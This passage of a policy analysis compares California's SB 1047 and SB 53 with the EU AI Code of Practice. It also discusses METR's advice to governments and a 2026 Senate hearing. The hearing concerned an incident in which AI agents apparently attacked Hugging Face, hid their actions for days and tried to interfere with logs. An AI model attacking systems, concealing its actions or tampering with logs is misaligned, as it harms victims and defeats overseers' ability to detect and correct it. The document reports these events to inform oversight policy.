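Lawmakers in California and the European Union have tried to replace that goodwill with legal duties. The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable models, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Painter does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the Code, though METR has sent governments a good deal of advice on the same questions.

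### What the three texts take from company policies

SB 1047 was the strictest of the three. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, essentially a frontier safety policy, that set out how it would test the model and under what conditions it would shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

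The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This rule did not depend on the company's own protocol, so a company could have stayed within all its own thresholds and still broken it.

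Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by size and cost, and could give the public false confidence when smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the compulsory audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it yearly, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But the journalist Benj Edwards pointed out in *California's newly signed AI law* (2025) that the law does not require companies to test their models.

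A committee strengthened the bill by requiring developers to include capability thresholds in the frameworks they publish, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft. Each developer still sets its own thresholds, but California's Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't comply with its published framework.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the duties from August 2026. Companies can sign an optional code and use it to show that they comply, but those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it some other way.

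The Code's safety chapter also calls for a framework with risk levels that the company defines. But every signatory has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it may not simply go ahead.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | EU Code, safety chapter (optional) |
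|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | For the framework: developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Who sets the thresholds | The bill defines the forbidden harms; the company designs the tests | The company | The company, for four risks named in the Code |
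| What the public sees | Redacted protocol | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Yearly outside auditor; Attorney General | Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
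| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for a repeat, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of its categories cover only incidents in which someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to fit this exception. It might well fit, since Painter told the Senate that the agents spent days hiding what they had done and tried to interfere with logs, as Liu reported. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk was high enough.

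The deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had already called the FBI. A reporting law does little during that week unless it also requires companies to monitor their agents.

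### When a company weakens its own stop rule

Suppose a company has promised to stop training if its protections fall behind, and then withdraws the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise in its legal framework but lets the company weaken or withdraw the promise first. The company has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission, and from then on it only has to follow the weaker version. The Attorney General could sue if the company had ignored the old rule while it was still in force, or had misled the public about its handling of catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small next to the cost of delaying a frontier model.

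The promise may not be in the company's SB 53 framework, because the law doesn't require a stop rule. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy. A company that does this can put its strictest promises in the voluntary policy, which the law doesn't require it to follow. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to those promises.

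SB 1047 would not have let anyone veto the change either. The company would have published a redacted protocol, and the Attorney General could have seen the full one. But the company's duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases would have applied whatever the new protocol said, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the model on those grounds.

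A company that has signed the EU Code and changes its framework must send the AI Office the full revised version within five business days of confirming the change, and explain what it changed and why. The public might see only a summary. The company can loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code still requires it to apply them before going ahead. If the AI Office thinks the new criteria fall short of the Act, the Commission can ultimately order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are the only rules now in force that let an authority keep the model from customers, and they cover only customers in the EU. An American company could probably continue training the model and using it at home.

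### METR's advice to governments

METR had argued that this is a serious gap in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. According to the post, testing a model just before release comes too late because the company may already have been using it internally for months. During that time, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. METR's *Updates* page says the post explains why such testing "is not an adequate framework for AI risk management". SB 53 partly addresses the gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In June 2025 METR published its views on what companies should disclose so that outsiders can follow the risks from frontier models.

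METR gave its fullest advice to the US government between those two posts, in a submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead work on formal standards for how and when developers test for dangerous abilities. It argued that companies alone could not get standards written and followed. As evidence, it quoted Google's warning that its own protections would work only if other companies adopted similar ones, the same condition Painter had welcomed the month before. It called for narrow standards, because safeguards are expensive and many AI systems are plainly not dangerous.

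METR also wanted the government to prepare stronger measures that would require companies to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale, accept outside oversight of their safety plans, and tighten security once their models passed a capability threshold. SB 53 contains none of these in full. But METR asked the government only to "prepare and consider" them "as future circumstances may warrant", which is much weaker than asking Congress to pass them, and it did not say what circumstances would be enough.

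Some of the recommendations would help companies as much as constrain them. METR suggested that the government test companies' defences by attacking them as a hostile state would, and share intelligence about threats. It also suggested that the government and companies might build highly secure data centres together. This would ease the problem Painter had raised of what security costs small companies, though the submission focused mainly on defending the leading developers against foreign states.

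AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and write guidance, were important to this plan. METR said companies would need the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help them run tests securely and quickly. Tests for weapons abilities may involve classified information, so METR proposed using specialists already in government, such as those at the Department of Homeland Security's chemical security centre. It wanted speed because delay would hold back harmless models and leave a dangerous one unsecured for longer.

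METR has been a partner of the UK institute and joined the consortium of outside groups that advised the American one. In September 2024 it commented on the US institute's draft guidance on misuse, asking for more on how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to make safeguards robust. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, which supervises some of the companies METR advises. METR's technical knowledge is useful to both governments and companies, but a government that wants its own view of what companies can reasonably do should not rely only on METR.

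METR staff have also helped write voluntary standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should publish to show that their tests for chemical and biological dangers are rigorous. Such a standard could help with Painter's complaint that companies blur the difference between exploring a model's abilities and finding the limits of those abilities. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but companies still choose how closely to follow those standards.

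### What Painter asked of the Senate

At the September hearing, Painter called for more public disclosure about what frontier models can do and about incidents involving them, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. His written testimony also discussed how to anticipate future incidents. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, similarly worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents there had been, since companies may never make many of them public.

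A company would still decide whether to release a model if it had a duty to disclose or faced an outside investigation, though an investigation would let someone else examine the evidence. A licence would require the company to get permission first, liability would make it pay for harm afterwards, and a pause would stop the work altogether. Coverage of the hearing attributes the proposals that went beyond disclosure to people other than Painter.

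Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. METR now has roughly this kind of access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn also wanted companies to keep human-readable records of models' reasoning.

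Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wanted more transparency and a slowdown. He said companies should have to disclose their incident logs and how much of their computing power goes to safety research. His example was METR's own investigation, in which OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents. In his published remarks, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Recent estimates suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he proposed cutting that share to something like 10%. He wanted the government to intervene because the companies had so far only talked about slowing down.

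The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, plans a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that hacking laws may be hard to use because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He wanted strict liability for serious physical harm, so that victims would not have to prove the developer had been careless.

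Liability might give a company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But a court can award damages only after the harm is done, and victims need evidence of what happened. The disclosure Painter asks for would help them get it, so his request complements Hawley's fairly well.

Other Democrats wanted the government to examine models itself. Richard Blumenthal urged support for a bill he wrote with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. House members had already proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models and, separately, requiring security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported in July.

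A proposal reported by Common Dreams is closer to METR's own work. It would create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The body could compel documents and testimony, which METR could not do at OpenAI, and could bring in groups like METR. That July, METR had published a post on what questions outside investigations of misbehaving agents should answer and what access they might need.

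The White House was still relying on companies' promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment to safety controls and audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Kim said at the hearing that the country could not depend on voluntary commitments from companies and needed outside input to keep them from being "just empty declarations".

### Objections to turning the policies into law

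Some critics think it is too early for binding rules. When the California legislature was debating SB 1047, Anthropic argued that safety practices were still developing and that companies needed room to experiment. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a way to build evidence for later regulation.

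This objection has some force because models quickly outgrow their tests, so a statute that required a particular test would soon be out of date. But a law can set the duty and let an agency revise the tests, which is close to what METR proposed for NIST. The argument for waiting also weakens as the incidents become more serious.

Other opponents worry about cost and competition. Companies lobbying against SB 53 said it would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have reduced duplication, but Californians would have lost some public disclosure, since much of the information the Code requires goes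 only to the AI Office.

At the Senate hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. His colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents run loose. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American AI research would slow China's progress too. These arguments mainly concern a pause or a cap on computing power. Publishing a safety framework or reporting a break-in seems unlikely to make an American company lose its lead, provided it can redact its technical secrets.

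People who want stronger regulation object that disclosure leaves too much to the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes California's own expert report on AI policy, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited regulatory regime". Another Stanford article, *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), contrasts the law with the inspections and institutional monitoring that governments use for nuclear power.

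SB 53 could also make company policies worse. The Attorney General can enforce a precise published threshold more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer promise. The state could prevent this by setting minimum thresholds, which SB 53 does not do. Painter had said in 2025 that governments could be stricter with companies than companies are with themselves.
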